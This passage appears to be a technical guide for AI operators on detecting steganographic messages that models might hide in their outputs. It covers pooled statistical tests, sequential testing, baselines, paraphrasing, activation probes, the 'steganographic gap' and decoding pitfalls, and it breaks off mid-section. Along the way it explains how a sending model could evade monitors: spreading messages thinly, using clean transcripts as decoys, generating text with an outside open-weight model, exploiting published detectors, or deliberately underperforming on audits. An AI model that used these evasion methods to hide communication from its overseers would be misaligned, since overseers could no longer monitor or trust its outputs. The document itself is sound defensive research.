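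The model would first have to know its own word probabilities accurately in each context. A small mistake might not matter much. If a model aimed to use the more common of two synonyms 70% of the time but used it 68% of the time, the best test would need about 2,800 slots to catch half of the messages at a false-positive rate of 1%. Avoiding mistakes entirely is much harder, because the model would also have to preserve every dependence between one word choice and the next.

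The sampling software draws the tokens, so the model can reliably write a particular synonym only by giving it a probability close to 100%. Over many messages, the synonyms might still appear in their normal 70/30 split, with zero divergence in the text. But an operator who recomputed the probabilities would find near-certain choices where an earlier, trusted version of the model had been undecided. This check requires access to the model's probabilities and a trusted version for comparison.

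Agents hiding messages also need a shared key that the operator doesn't have, which is difficult to arrange. Two copies of a model might share a code that nobody explicitly taught them, because they have the same weights, but the operator has those weights too and can run a third copy to look for the message. A key in a prompt or a memory file would be in the operator's logs. The agents could try to agree on a key during their conversation, but *A square root law for active wardens* (2011) finds that a monitor who alters the messages can postpone that first agreement indefinitely. This result does not apply to agents that already share a key.

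The experiments so far don't show a model meeting these conditions. Karpov and Schulz and colleagues judged concealment mainly by whether another model noticed anything, which is a much easier standard than matching the clean distribution. Even the most accurate model in Karpov's main test garbled most of its longer messages. An unaided model is therefore unlikely to achieve perfect security at present. However, these results come from prompted codes and fairly small training runs, and models have improved quickly at simpler kinds of hiding.

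A model may not need near-perfect security to send a useful message. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best test detects one bit hidden in a single 70/30 slot 1.7% of the time. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, though the receiver would need to know which slot to read.

An agent that can run code could also use a separate open-weight model, with software that controls the sampling, to produce text that is perfectly secure by that model's standards. If the agent then submitted the text as its own answer, the operator would compare it with the probabilities of the agent's own model, and the difference might be easy to detect. Fleshman found frequent differences even between models of the same family. Text that the agent could plausibly have copied from elsewhere, such as a quoted document, would be harder to judge, because the operator doesn't know the exact distribution of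 such text when it contains no hidden message.

Even a perfectly secure scheme hides a message only from a monitor that examines the text alone. Anwar and colleagues point out that a sender usually hides a message so that the receiver can use it, and the receiver's later actions may reveal that the text contained one.

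## Pooling weak evidence across transcripts

A hidden message may leave too little evidence in one transcript for any test to find, but the evidence adds up if the sender keeps hiding messages. In the synonym example, the model picks the rarer of two words in 30% of slots when it writes clean text and in 50% when it hides a message. An answer with four slots then contains an average of 1.2 rarer words if it is clean and 2 if it is not, and the standard deviation for clean answers is about 0.9. Over 30 answers, the averages grow to 36 and 60 while the standard deviation grows only to about 5, so the gap is nearly five standard deviations. Researchers who look for hidden messages in images call combining evidence in this way pooled steganalysis.

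### Which transcripts to group

Pooling works only if the group contains enough of the sender's transcripts and not too many others. The 30 answers contain about 24 extra uses of the rarer word. If the operator pooled them with a million clean answers from the same model version, chance alone would move the total by about 900, which would hide the extra 24. Groups can also be too small. If the sender had used ten accounts with three answers each, each account's count would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected value.

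The best way to group transcripts depends on who might be sending hidden messages. Grouping by account helps detect a user who plants messages, and grouping by pairs of agents helps detect a code that one agent writes and another reads. If fine-tuning taught a model to hide secrets, all of that version's transcripts may contain evidence, regardless of customer. Grouping by task can expose a trigger in the prompt, and grouping by time can expose behaviour that began after an update. An operator can try several groupings, but each one adds tests and so increases the chance of a false alarm.

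The base rate also depends on whether the unit is a transcript or an account. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 transcripts carries a message and that every account has the same number of transcripts. If senders hide a message in every transcript, 1 in 100,000 accounts belongs to a sender. If they do so in 1 of every 100 transcripts, 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a sender, but the evidence in each of those accounts is much weaker.

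### Spreading a message or concentrating it

Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), described a suspect's computer that holds many pictures and authorities whose detector has a fairly high false-positive rate. If they test each picture separately, they will get many alarms even if the owner has never hidden anything, so they need one verdict on the whole collection. A guilty owner can either hide a little data in every picture or fill a few pictures completely.

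Ker's detector estimates how much of a picture's capacity a message takes up, with random errors around the true value. Ker analysed three ways of combining the estimates:

- Count how many are above zero. In a clean collection, about half should be.
- Take their average.
- Find the share of pictures with messages, and the size of those messages, that would best explain all the estimates. Then test whether this explanation fits much better than "no messages" does (a generalised likelihood ratio test).

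The count gives huge and barely positive estimates the same weight, so it is weakest against a sender who fills a few pictures. The average depends only on the total amount hidden, so the sender gains nothing by concentrating the message or spreading it out. Very small messages are harder to detect with the likelihood ratio test when they are spread over every picture, while larger messages are harder to detect when they are concentrated in a few. Ker was surprised that concentrating a message could help the sender, because people expect spreading it thinly to be safer.

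Ker then ran tens of millions of tests on 14,000 photographs. Averaging generally worked best, although the likelihood ratio test looked likely to overtake it on larger collections. Detection was poor when a message filled 1% of the capacity of 10 pictures, 0.3% of the capacity of 100 or 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000, but at each of these percentages it improved quickly in larger collections. These limits fit the square root law.

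Later work supports the average as a default. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) reports that Cogranne showed averaging to be the best way to pool the scores of one sender's images. A monitor who knows how the sender divided the message can do better, but a monitor would rarely know this. For that case, *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) derives a rule that weights each score by the shift that the hidden data should cause in that image.

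Dworetzky and Fridrich also found that the amount of data a sender can safely hide may grow faster than the square root law predicts if the sender has a copy of the monitor's detector. In those tests, the amount grew as the number of images raised to a power between 0.72 and 0.85, because some images barely change the detector's score whatever they contain. A hundred times as many images could hold about 27 to 50 times as much data, instead of ten times. The exponent generally fell when the sender had a different detector, so they advise monitors to keep their detectors secret. An operator who publishes a hidden-message screen, or lets customers query it freely, loses this protection.

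An average is sensitive to extreme scores. The distribution that best fitted Ker's estimates had such heavy tails that its variance was infinite, and pooling reduces such noise more slowly. In text, one long base64 string could dominate an account's average. Capping each transcript's score prevents this but makes it easier to miss a sender who concentrates messages in a few transcripts.

### Wald's test with two boundaries

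Ker's methods assume a complete collection, whereas an account keeps producing transcripts. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each transcript, the tester multiplies a running likelihood ratio by the ratio for the new transcript and compares the result with two boundaries:

upper boundary = (1 − miss rate) / false-positive rate

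lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

For a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a miss rate of 10%, the boundaries are 90,000 and about 0.1. The tester raises an alarm at the upper boundary, clears the account at the lower one, and otherwise waits for the next transcript.

An approximation in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the average number of transcripts needed. If each one carries a message in four synonym slots, and so adds 0.349 nats, the result is:

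average number ≈ (0.9 × ln 90,000 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) / 0.349 ≈ 29

The numerator is the average logarithm of the ratio when the test stops, and the denominator is how much each transcript adds to that logarithm. The tester would clear a clean account after about 7 transcripts on average. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 45 transcripts, whether or not the account is clean, to reach the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average in either case.

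The figure of 29 applies only if every transcript carries a message and the tester knows the pattern. The number grows quickly if the sender leaves most transcripts clean, even if the tester knows what share carries a message:

| Share of transcripts with a message | Evidence per transcript (nats) | Transcripts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.349 | 29 |
| 50% | 0.095 | 105 |
| 10% | 0.0046 | 2,200 |
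| 1% | 0.00005 | 200,000 |

When few transcripts contain hidden messages, a tenfold cut in their share raises the number of transcripts needed for detection about a hundredfold. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* argues that pooling may fail in practice because a sender will probably hide messages in only a few images and post the rest as decoys.

A tester who misjudges the share of transcripts that contain a message can do much worse than the table suggests. If the tester expects a message in every transcript but only 10% have one, the clean transcripts lower the ratio more than the others raise it, and the tester usually clears the account wrongly after about nine transcripts. Under that assumption, the ratio tends to fall whenever the true share is below about 49%.

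Even if the tester removed the lower boundary and never cleared anyone, an account's clean history would still count in its favour. After 100 clean transcripts, the logarithm of the ratio would be about −33, and the sender could hide messages in more than 90 further transcripts before the logarithm returned to zero. Starting a new test every week limits this problem but creates new chances of a false alarm. *A sequential method for online steganalysis* deals with this trade-off for a stream of images. Its test limits the chance of a false alarm over a given number of clean images, and aims to detect as many messages as possible within a set delay.

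### How pooling magnifies a wrong baseline

Suppose the model honestly uses the more common synonym 68% of the time, but the tester assumes 70%. In 10,000 slots, the tester expects 3,000 uses of the rarer word and finds about 3,200:

z = (3,200 − 3,000) / √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.4

The text contains no hidden messages, but if the baseline were perfect, clean text would score this high less than once in 100,000 tries. An operator who set the threshold for a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would flag just over half of all clean accounts with this much text.

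With 100 slots, the same mistake gives a z-score of only 0.44, but with 40,000 slots it gives 8.7. Random noise averages out as the sample grows, but the error in the baseline is the same in every transcript, so its z-score grows with the square root of the number of slots. For example, the standard sampler failed when Fleshman pooled about 880,000 tokens.

Ker had this problem with photographs. On the 14,000 clean photographs in the main tests, the detector's average estimate was 0.00018 of capacity, which was close enough to zero. On some other kinds of image, such as colour pictures that had never been compressed, it was 0.005 or more. The pooled detectors can't distinguish that error from a sender who fills 0.5% of every picture, so they produce many false positives. The synonym test has the same ambiguity, because a sender who used a tenth of the slots would also lower a 70% rate to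 68%.

Ker suggests subtracting the largest plausible error. If the honest rate might be anywhere from 68% to 70%, the operator tests against 68%, which misses most senders who would lower the rate by less than two points. Alternatively, Ker suggests estimating the baseline from the suspect's own material and looking for items that stand out. That can catch a sender who concentrates messages, but not one who spreads them evenly. It also weakens the evidence, so for an account with messages in 10% of its transcripts, the average number of transcripts needed would rise from about 2,200 to about 12,000.

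### Measuring the baseline

An operator can avoid guessing the baseline by rerunning the account's prompts on the same software at about the same time and counting the synonyms in the new answers. If the subject matter lowers the honest rate to 68%, these controls will show it. Using one control answer per transcript doubles the variance of the comparison, so the operator needs about twice as many transcripts as with a known baseline, but with four controls per transcript, the operator needs only about a quarter more.

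The controls have to leave out the suspected cause. If an instruction in the prompt tells the model to hide a message, the operator must remove it before the rerun, or the controls will contain messages too. If the suspected cause is the model itself, the operator needs an older, trusted version for comparison, and ordinary differences in style between the versions can again look like a signal.

A random-effects model accepts that honest rates differ between accounts and adds this variation to the expected noise. If the rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the variance of the count over n slots is about:

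variance = n × 0.3 × 0.7 + n² × 0.02²

At 10,000 slots, the standard deviation is about 205 instead of 46, and the z-score falls from 4.4 to about 1. This prevents the false alarm, but it also limits pooling, because the second term dominates as n grows and the z-score stops rising. However much text the operator collected, they would have only about an even chance of detecting a sender who lowered the rate by 8.5 points, using the 1-in-100,000 threshold.

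An operator can also estimate the variation from the accounts themselves. They calculate a z-score for every account of similar size, assume that most are clean, and use the middle of the distribution as an empirical null. If the scores centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an account at 4.4 is only 2.6 standard deviations above the centre. The method fails if most accounts carry messages, as they might if the model were the sender, because the null would then include the messages' effect on the scores.

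*Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevny, 2014) describes a large-scale test of this idea by Pevny and Ker. They collected images from more than 70,000 accounts on a social network and used a random 4,000 of them in the experiments. In each trial they took 100 to 1,600 accounts, with 100 images each, and hid a message in one account's images. A program measured how much each account's images differed from every other account's, then ranked the accounts by their distance from their nearest neighbours.

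The ranking identified the guilty account when the message was large enough. With a smaller message, the result depended on how the program summarised the images. For one hiding program, the guilty account's average rank among 100 accounts was 40 with a general-purpose summary (a random guess would give 50.5) and between 2 and 9 with a summary that the researchers had tuned on other hiding programs. But a ranking always puts some account first, even if every account is clean. Most trials had exactly one guilty account, so they don't show how to decide whether there is one at all.

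Pevny reports that differences between innocent people's images were the main cause of false accusations. In a separate test with nine photographers, the researchers tried subtracting each photographer's average, measured on clean images. This lowered the highest error rate for any photographer from 13.7% to 7.8%, but raised the rate for some others. They also tried a classifier that could abstain. On images from unfamiliar photographers, it reduced the false-positive rate from 16.5% to 2.8%, but abstained on 54% of the images. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an operator who uses alarms to accuse people.

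### Testing many accounts, many times

Even with a perfect baseline, an operator who tests 100,000 clean accounts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 should expect one false alarm. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) note in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* that high false-alarm rates make it increasingly difficult to identify a single sender in a social network.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100,000 accounts below 5%, the operator flags an account only if its p-value is below 1 in 2 million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9. This works even if the tests are related, but it misses senders with weaker evidence against them.

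The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged accounts. With m accounts and an acceptable rate of q, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the first a limit of q/m, the second 2q/m, the third 3q/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and flag that account and all those before it.

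With 100,000 accounts and a rate of 10%, the limits are 1 in a million, 2 in a million, and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.1, 1.5, 3.4, 3.8 and 9 in a million, and all later ones exceed their limits. The third is above its limit, but the fourth is within its own, so the procedure flags the first four accounts. Bonferroni at the same 10% would flag only the first.

The advantage shrinks when senders are very rare. If there are no senders, the procedure still flags somebody in about 10% of screens, and every flag is false. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in particular ways.

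Both corrections assume the p-values are correct, so neither protects against a wrong baseline. The p-values are also hard to test directly. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need 6 million clean accounts without an alarm to confirm a false-positive rate of 1 in 2 million per account. A pooled screen therefore must rely more on theory than a screen of single transcripts does.

Testing an account repeatedly as its transcripts accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-positive rate and the operator runs it after each fifth of the data, a clean account has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. That chance approaches 100% if the operator keeps testing indefinitely as the account grows. Wald's upper boundary avoids this problem. With a boundary of 100,000, a clean account's likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching it, however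 often the operator checks, provided that the assumed probabilities are right.

### Waiting for several alarms

A simpler way to pool evidence is to act on an account only after a set number of alarms. Such a rule needs a limit on how many transcripts it covers. With a false-positive rate of 1% per transcript and independent errors, a clean account would reach three alarms with these probabilities:

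| Transcripts from the account | Chance of three or more false alarms |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Without a limit, the rule would flag nearly every busy customer. The errors are also often related, so three alarms may provide little more evidence than one.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how long a security system should wait before acting on an alarm when hackers are a tiny share of users. The paper derives an optimal waiting time, which is difficult to apply in many situations, and a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than two common approaches, acting after a fixed number of alarms and the Bayes policy. For hidden messages, the harm from waiting depends on what the receiver can do with the messages that arrive in the meantime.

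All of these methods except the simplest comparisons between model versions require the operator to link transcripts to a user, an agent or a task, which raises privacy concerns that screening single transcripts may not. Pevny's project removed personal information and anonymised the files but still recorded which images came from the same account. With Wald's test, the operator could store as little as one number per account and delete each transcript after scoring it. But if the baseline later turned out to be 68% instead of 70%, that number would be useless. Keeping the synonym counts for each type of prompt would let the operator recalculate the score, although an analyst would still need the text to investigate an alarm.

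## Checking whether an alarm is a real message

The screen in the first worked example raised about 10,000 false alarms along with 9 real ones. Follow-up tests can sort them, because each test multiplies the odds again. Suppose a follow-up test passes 90% of real messages and 0.9% of false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 100, and a second, independent test does equally well:

| Stage | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
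|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After one follow-up test | 8.1 | 90 | 8% |
| After two | 7.3 | 0.8 | 90% |

The second test runs on only about 98 transcripts, so it is practical even if it is slow and expensive. Adding it improves precision, but the two tests together miss nearly two of the nine messages.

### When two tests make the same mistake

The 90% figure depends on the tests failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 false alarms contain a pasted licence key, and both follow-up tests always pass these because they look for improbable wording. Each test passes 0.4% of the other false alarms. The first test still leaves about 90 false alarms, but 50 of them contain a key. The second test removes nearly all of the other 40 and none of the 50. Precision rises from 8% to about 13%, and the second test's likelihood ratio is only 1.6.

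An operator therefore has to measure each follow-up test on clean transcripts that have already passed the earlier stages. By the 3/n rule, the operator needs about 330 such transcripts, with no passes, to show that at most 0.9% pass the second test. Only about 1 clean transcript in 11,000 reaches the second test, so the operator would have to start with about 3.7 million. It is usually easier to choose tests that work in different ways, so that a licence key or an odd writing style is unlikely to pass them all.

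### Drawing fresh answers to the same prompt

If the same prompt keeps producing the suspicious pattern, the pattern probably comes from the model's usual behavior or the prompt's instructions. Suppose the analyst writes a description of the pattern, then finds it in 40 of 100 new answers to that prompt. Even if every real message contained the pattern, its likelihood ratio would be only about 2.5. If it appears in none of 300 new answers, its rate in clean text is probably below 1%, and the ratio could be 100 or more.

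If the flagged answer looks rare among fresh answers to the same prompt, that is weaker evidence of a hidden message than it seems, because the detector picked this transcript from a million others for being unusual. A clean answer that scored highly by chance will also look rare among the fresh answers. Resampling therefore removes false alarms caused by the prompt or the model's habits, but not those caused by chance. It can also miss a model that hides a message in every answer, unless the fresh answers come from a trusted version of the model.

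A more direct version of the test changes the information that a hidden message might carry. If the prompt contains a password, the analyst replaces it with another and generates a second set of answers. Advice about tomatoes, for example, should not depend on the password. If the word choices in the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, information about the password is reaching the text. This can still have an innocent explanation, such as the user having asked whether the password was strong.

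### Paraphrasing the text and repeating the task

Roger's test of Claude 3.7 and Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 both checked whether paraphrasing reduced performance. In this kind of test, the testers collect reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have contained useful information.

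Anwar and colleagues tested the assumption that paraphrasing removes codes. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that revealed in a hidden way whether the applicant was English or Welsh. In this invented data, nationality decided the outcome, and a reader who didn't know it could predict only about 70% of decisions. They tried six codes and two paraphrasing prompts, a mild one adapted from Roger's and an aggressive one that told the model to disrupt every possible channel. The table shows how often a decoder that knew the code still predicted the decision (in per cent):

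| Where the code was | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Style of list | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Invented categories of risk | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last two codes survived because they were part of the meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. So a text may contain a code even if performance doesn't drop.

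A drop after paraphrasing is also ambiguous, because paraphrasing can damage the ordinary content. The aggressive paraphraser damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries that Anwar and colleagues checked, for instance by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. When clean summaries were paraphrased, a reader who knew none of the codes fell from 69% to 66% overall and from 67% to 59% on loans that should have been refused. An analyst can allow for this damage by paraphrasing clean texts in the same way. If clean texts lose only 3 points, damage is unlikely to explain a loss of 26 points, as with the list styles.

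Anwar and colleagues taught models all six codes through supervised training, and they note that codes that arise on their own might be more fragile. Their results show that paraphrasing can fail as a test, but not how often it would fail.

### Changing one suspected value

An analyst who has a guess about the code can test it by changing the encoded value. Suppose a model seems to be hiding a running total in its word choices, and the suspected code gives 7 at some point. The analyst swaps a word so that the code gives 8, lets the model continue, and predicts that the final total will be one too high. If the model gives exactly that wrong answer in 60% of trials, and a model whose total did not depend on the word choices would do so in 2%, the likelihood ratio is 30. Schulz and colleagues used this kind of test to check that hidden steps affected the answer.

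The analyst also needs control edits that change the same number of words but leave the encoded value intact, since any clumsy edit might change what the model does. With those controls, the test can show that a particular value in the text causes a particular result, which neither resampling nor paraphrasing can do. But a failed prediction is weak evidence against a hidden message, because the guess about the code may be wrong, or the message may be meant for somebody else, in which case changing it won't affect the sender's own later steps.

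### Probing activations

An operator with the model's weights can look for the message in the model's activations. Westphal and colleagues trained simple probes to recover the prompt's secret from these activations. In the later layers, the probes were up to 33% more accurate on models fine-tuned to leak secrets than on the base models. The difference remained when nobody could decode the secret from the output.

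Comparing the suspect model with its base model matters more than the probe's accuracy, because any model that has read a secret may represent it internally. A harmless fine-tuned model that has learned to copy account numbers into forms might also retain such details longer than its base model does, so the operator should also compare the suspect with harmlessly fine-tuned models. A probe also needs examples of the target information, and its result is evidence about the model rather than any one transcript.

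### The steganographic gap, step by step

To measure the steganographic gap, Anwar and colleagues compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a sentinel, who doesn't. When a model is suspected of leaving notes for itself, the receiver is that same model. The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose an auditing task with known answers, such as solving the original problem or recovering a secret from the text.
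2. Have the receiver do the task without the text and then with it. The improvement is the receiver's gain.
3. Measure the sentinel's gain in the same way, with the same prompts.
4. Subtract the sentinel's gain from the receiver's.

Both models have to answer at once, without writing any reasoning of their own. If the text makes a model worse, its gain counts as zero, since it could have ignored the text. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap:

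normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain)

A value of 0 means the sentinel benefits as much as the receiver, and a value of 1 means only the receiver benefits.

Anwar and colleagues trained three models to track a coin through a series of flips. One reasoned in plain words, one used two code words for heads and tails, and one used four. The four-word model gained 52 percentage points from its own reasoning. The two-word model, acting as sentinel, gained 37 points from the same text, so the normalised gap was 0.29. With the plain model as sentinel instead, the gap was 0.92. When the two-word model was the receiver and the plain model the sentinel, it was 0.70. In both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, the sentinel had never learned two of the receiver's code words, so the number of unknown words is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

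As expected, the gap also grew when the researchers put more of a text in code. They took reasoning by Qwen2.5-14B, rewrote some of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and showed the result to a sentinel. When the sentinel was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all words in cipher. In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, and the gap grew with the number of training examples.

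The measure is useful to an operator because it does not require a sample of clean text. It can also detect a message with zero divergence, which no test on the text alone can do, and a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if the task depends on it. However, the operator needs a suitable task and a sentinel as able as the receiver, and may choose either one wrongly.

### What can go wrong with the task and the sentinel

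The Rot13 experiment illustrates the first problem. On maths problems, the researchers had to spell out the numbers before applying the cipher. When they left the digits alone, the normalised gap never rose above about 0.15, because the sentinel could work out the answer from the digits. They then inserted remarks about being evaluated into some of the texts and made spotting those remarks the task. The gap rose sharply, although the encoding method had not changed.

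Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message would produce no gap on any of them. Adding tasks can reduce the number of missed messages, but not to zero. The test also misses a message that the receiver acts on later, or one that is useful only when combined with a fact missing from the test. A receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly on it. A watermark produces no gap either, which may suit an operator looking for harmful messages.

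A poor sentinel causes false positives. In the loan experiment, all six codes produced gaps of 27 to 52 points, including the two that survived paraphrasing. The largest gap was partly an error, because the summaries with coded headings were longer and more hesitant than those the sentinel had trained on. Its accuracy on them was 48%, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. Asking the sentinel to first rewrite each summary in its own style raised its accuracy to 65% and cut the gap to 35 points, so about a third of the original gap came from the unfamiliar style.

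One check is to try several sentinels and see whether the gap persists with the most capable ones, though more capable sentinels don't always have smaller gaps. In the cipher test, the GPT-5 sentinels had larger gaps than the GPT-4.1 sentinels, which belonged to the same family as the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models in one family may share habits that help them decode each other's text, or that the newer models' stricter guardrails interfered. Having the sentinel reason for longer can also help. On the coin task, this led sentinels to work out the code words more often, and the gap shrank.

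A signal that anyone can read should produce no gap between trained and untrained models. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to send such a signal by describing one group of loan applicants in a positive tone and the other in a negative tone. With these summaries, the trained model and an untrained one both predicted about 88% of the decisions.

The gap is an average over many texts, so it is hard to apply to a single alarm. If each of the four accuracies is near 50% and comes from 100 independent texts, the gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of 20 points is only modest evidence. With 1,000 texts each, the standard error falls to about 3 points. The method therefore suits an account or a fine-tuned model with many suspicious transcripts. It also requires running the receiver, which is impossible if the receiver is an unknown person outside the organisation.

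### Decoding and the number of rules tried

Reading the hidden message would seem to settle the matter. But an analyst who doesn't know the code has to try many decoding rules (the first letter of each sentence, every third word, and so on), and some will produce words by chance. Suppose the analyst tries 10,000 rules, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving readable text from a clean transcript. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

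1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

About 950 of the 10,000 false alarms would yield a "message". Even if all nine real messages decoded correctly, fewer than 1% of the decoded messages would be real. A single rule chosen beforehand would produce a false message in only about one in ten such batches.

### The Bible code

The best-known dispute about chance decodings concerns the Hebrew text of Genesis. In 1994, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg published a study in *Statistical Science* of words spelled by equally spaced letters, such as every 50th letter. They looked for the names of 32 famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, and the dates of their births or deaths, and measured how close together each name and its date lay. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the dates among the rabbis. They put the odds of so close a match by chance at 1 in 60,000.

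The Bible code researchers denied searching for a good result, saying that they had used a fixed list of names. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) argued that the list was not fixed, because each rabbi had many names, nicknames and acronyms, and the study used fewer than half of them. The result also depended heavily on a few rabbis. With four of the 32 removed, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance rose from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

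To find out how much this freedom mattered, McKay and colleagues made their own list. They kept 83 of the names, deleted 20 and added 29, justifying each change by the standards of the original. Their list gave odds of one in a million in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, and nothing of interest in Genesis. This is less surprising given how quickly the possible versions of an experiment multiply. Sixteen yes-or-no choices allow 65,536 versions, and 49 allow over 500 trillion. The versions are not independent, but there are far more than enough of them to find such a result.

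Witztum replied that the new list broke the rules used for the original list, which a specialist in rabbinical literature said he had prepared on his own. McKay and colleagues answered that most of these rules first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the lists. The two sides could not settle by argument which names were proper, so repeating the study gives stronger evidence. McKay and colleagues asked a historian who had not seen the original list to prepare names for the same rabbis. On the most favourable measure, about 23% of random shufflings of the dates did at least as well as the true dates. With 26 new rabbis, the figure was 40%.

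McKay and colleagues did not say how the original list came to favour the result, and it hardly matters to an analyst. Someone who sincerely believes in a code can make dozens of small decisions in its favour without noticing.

### Ciphers in Shakespeare, and the length of a message

The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman examined claims that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays and hid his name in them. In *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957), they required that a decoded message make sense and that the method produce only that message. Many claims failed because the decoder could rearrange letters or make exceptions to the decoding rule.

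Elizabeth Wells Gallup's claim was harder to dismiss, because it used a real cipher that Bacon had described. Two slightly different typefaces stand for two symbols, and each group of five symbols stands for a letter. Once the reader has sorted the letters by typeface, the cipher allows only one reading. But the Friedmans found that the printed letters did not fall clearly into two typefaces, and other people could not reproduce Gallup's readings.

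Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy systems (1949) provides a way to weigh such freedom against the length of a message. A letter picked at random from 26 holds 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English holds only about 1.5, because the surrounding letters make it partly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. A random string of n letters therefore reads as English with a probability of roughly 2^(−3.2n). The unicity distance is the length at which the expected number of false readings falls to about one:

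unicity distance = log₂(number of possible rules) / redundancy per letter

For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, and the distance is about 28 letters. For 10,000 decoding rules it is only about 4 letters, but that is for one text. An analyst who tries every rule on all 10,000 false alarms makes 100 million attempts:

| Length of message | False messages expected from 10,000 rules | False messages expected from one fixed rule |
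|---|---|---|
| 5 letters | 1,500 | 0.15 |
| 10 letters | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 15 letters | 0.0000004 | 0.00000000004 |

So a decoding is convincing if the analyst fixed the rule beforehand, or if the message is much longer than chance would likely produce across all the rules the analyst could have chosen. The table is somewhat optimistic, because letters taken from real text are not uniformly random and analysts tend to accept abbreviations, misspellings and fragments. A cautious analyst would therefore ask for a longer message than the table suggests.

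A longer message is no stronger as evidence if the reader's freedom grows at least as fast as the message's redundancy. A reader who could choose the typeface of every letter in Gallup's cipher would have 5 bits of freedom for each decoded letter. That exceeds the 3.2 bits of redundancy, so they could find any message of any length. If only two of every five letters were doubtful, the reader would have 2 bits of freedom, and each decoded letter would still provide 1.2 bits of evidence.

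An encrypted message has no redundancy, so an analyst without the key can't recognise a correct decoding by reading it, but may still be able to compare it with something known. The four-letter secrets in the experiments by Westphal and colleagues have 456,976 possible values, so a fixed rule would produce the right one by chance about once in 457,000 tries. If the analyst tries 10,000 rules, the chance that at least one produces it rises to about 2%.

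An analyst who has found a rule by searching can still test it fairly by freezing it and applying it to transcripts from the same source that weren't used in the search. They can also change a value and apply the rule to the model's new response, which had no influence on the choice of rule. The analyst should also run the whole search on clean answers to similar prompts, much as McKay and colleagues did with *War and Peace*. If the search finds messages there just as often, the original finding is not evidence of a hidden message.

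### Recording an unresolved alarm

Some alarms will end with neither a convincing message nor an innocent explanation. An alarm that has passed one test with a likelihood ratio of 100 has about an 8% chance of being real in the opening example, and closing it as false would throw that information away. A useful record contains:

- the exact text, including invisible characters, which copying can remove;
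- everything the model had in its context, with the model version, sampling settings and software;
- the detector's version, its score and the threshold;
- every follow-up test in the order the analyst ran it, with its result and the clean sample behind its likelihood ratio;
- every decoding rule the analyst tried, including those that produced nothing;
- the tests that nobody could run, and what access they would need;
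- the final odds, as a range, and what new evidence would reopen the case.

The analyst should also sample and save a few hundred new answers right away, because the company may withdraw the model before anyone returns to the case.

Unresolved alarms also affect the upper bound on the base rate, which depends on the chance that the search finds and confirms a message. When operators measure that chance with planted messages, any planted message whose alarm remains unresolved counts as a miss.

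## Rewriting every response or only the flagged ones

An operator who can't tell which alarms are real can still try to destroy hidden messages by having a program rewrite answers before readers see them. A message that depends on the exact wording may then be unrecoverable. The operator can rewrite every answer, which requires no detector, or only those that raise an alarm, which leaves most text unchanged but lets every missed message through intact.

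### The same rewriter under three policies

Dimgba and Williams compared these policies with StegoGuard-LM, a system that sits between a model and its reader. Of their 160 clean answers, 104 could hold a message in each of three carriers (token choice, synonyms and invisible characters). The main comparison used those 104 answers and the three stego versions of each.

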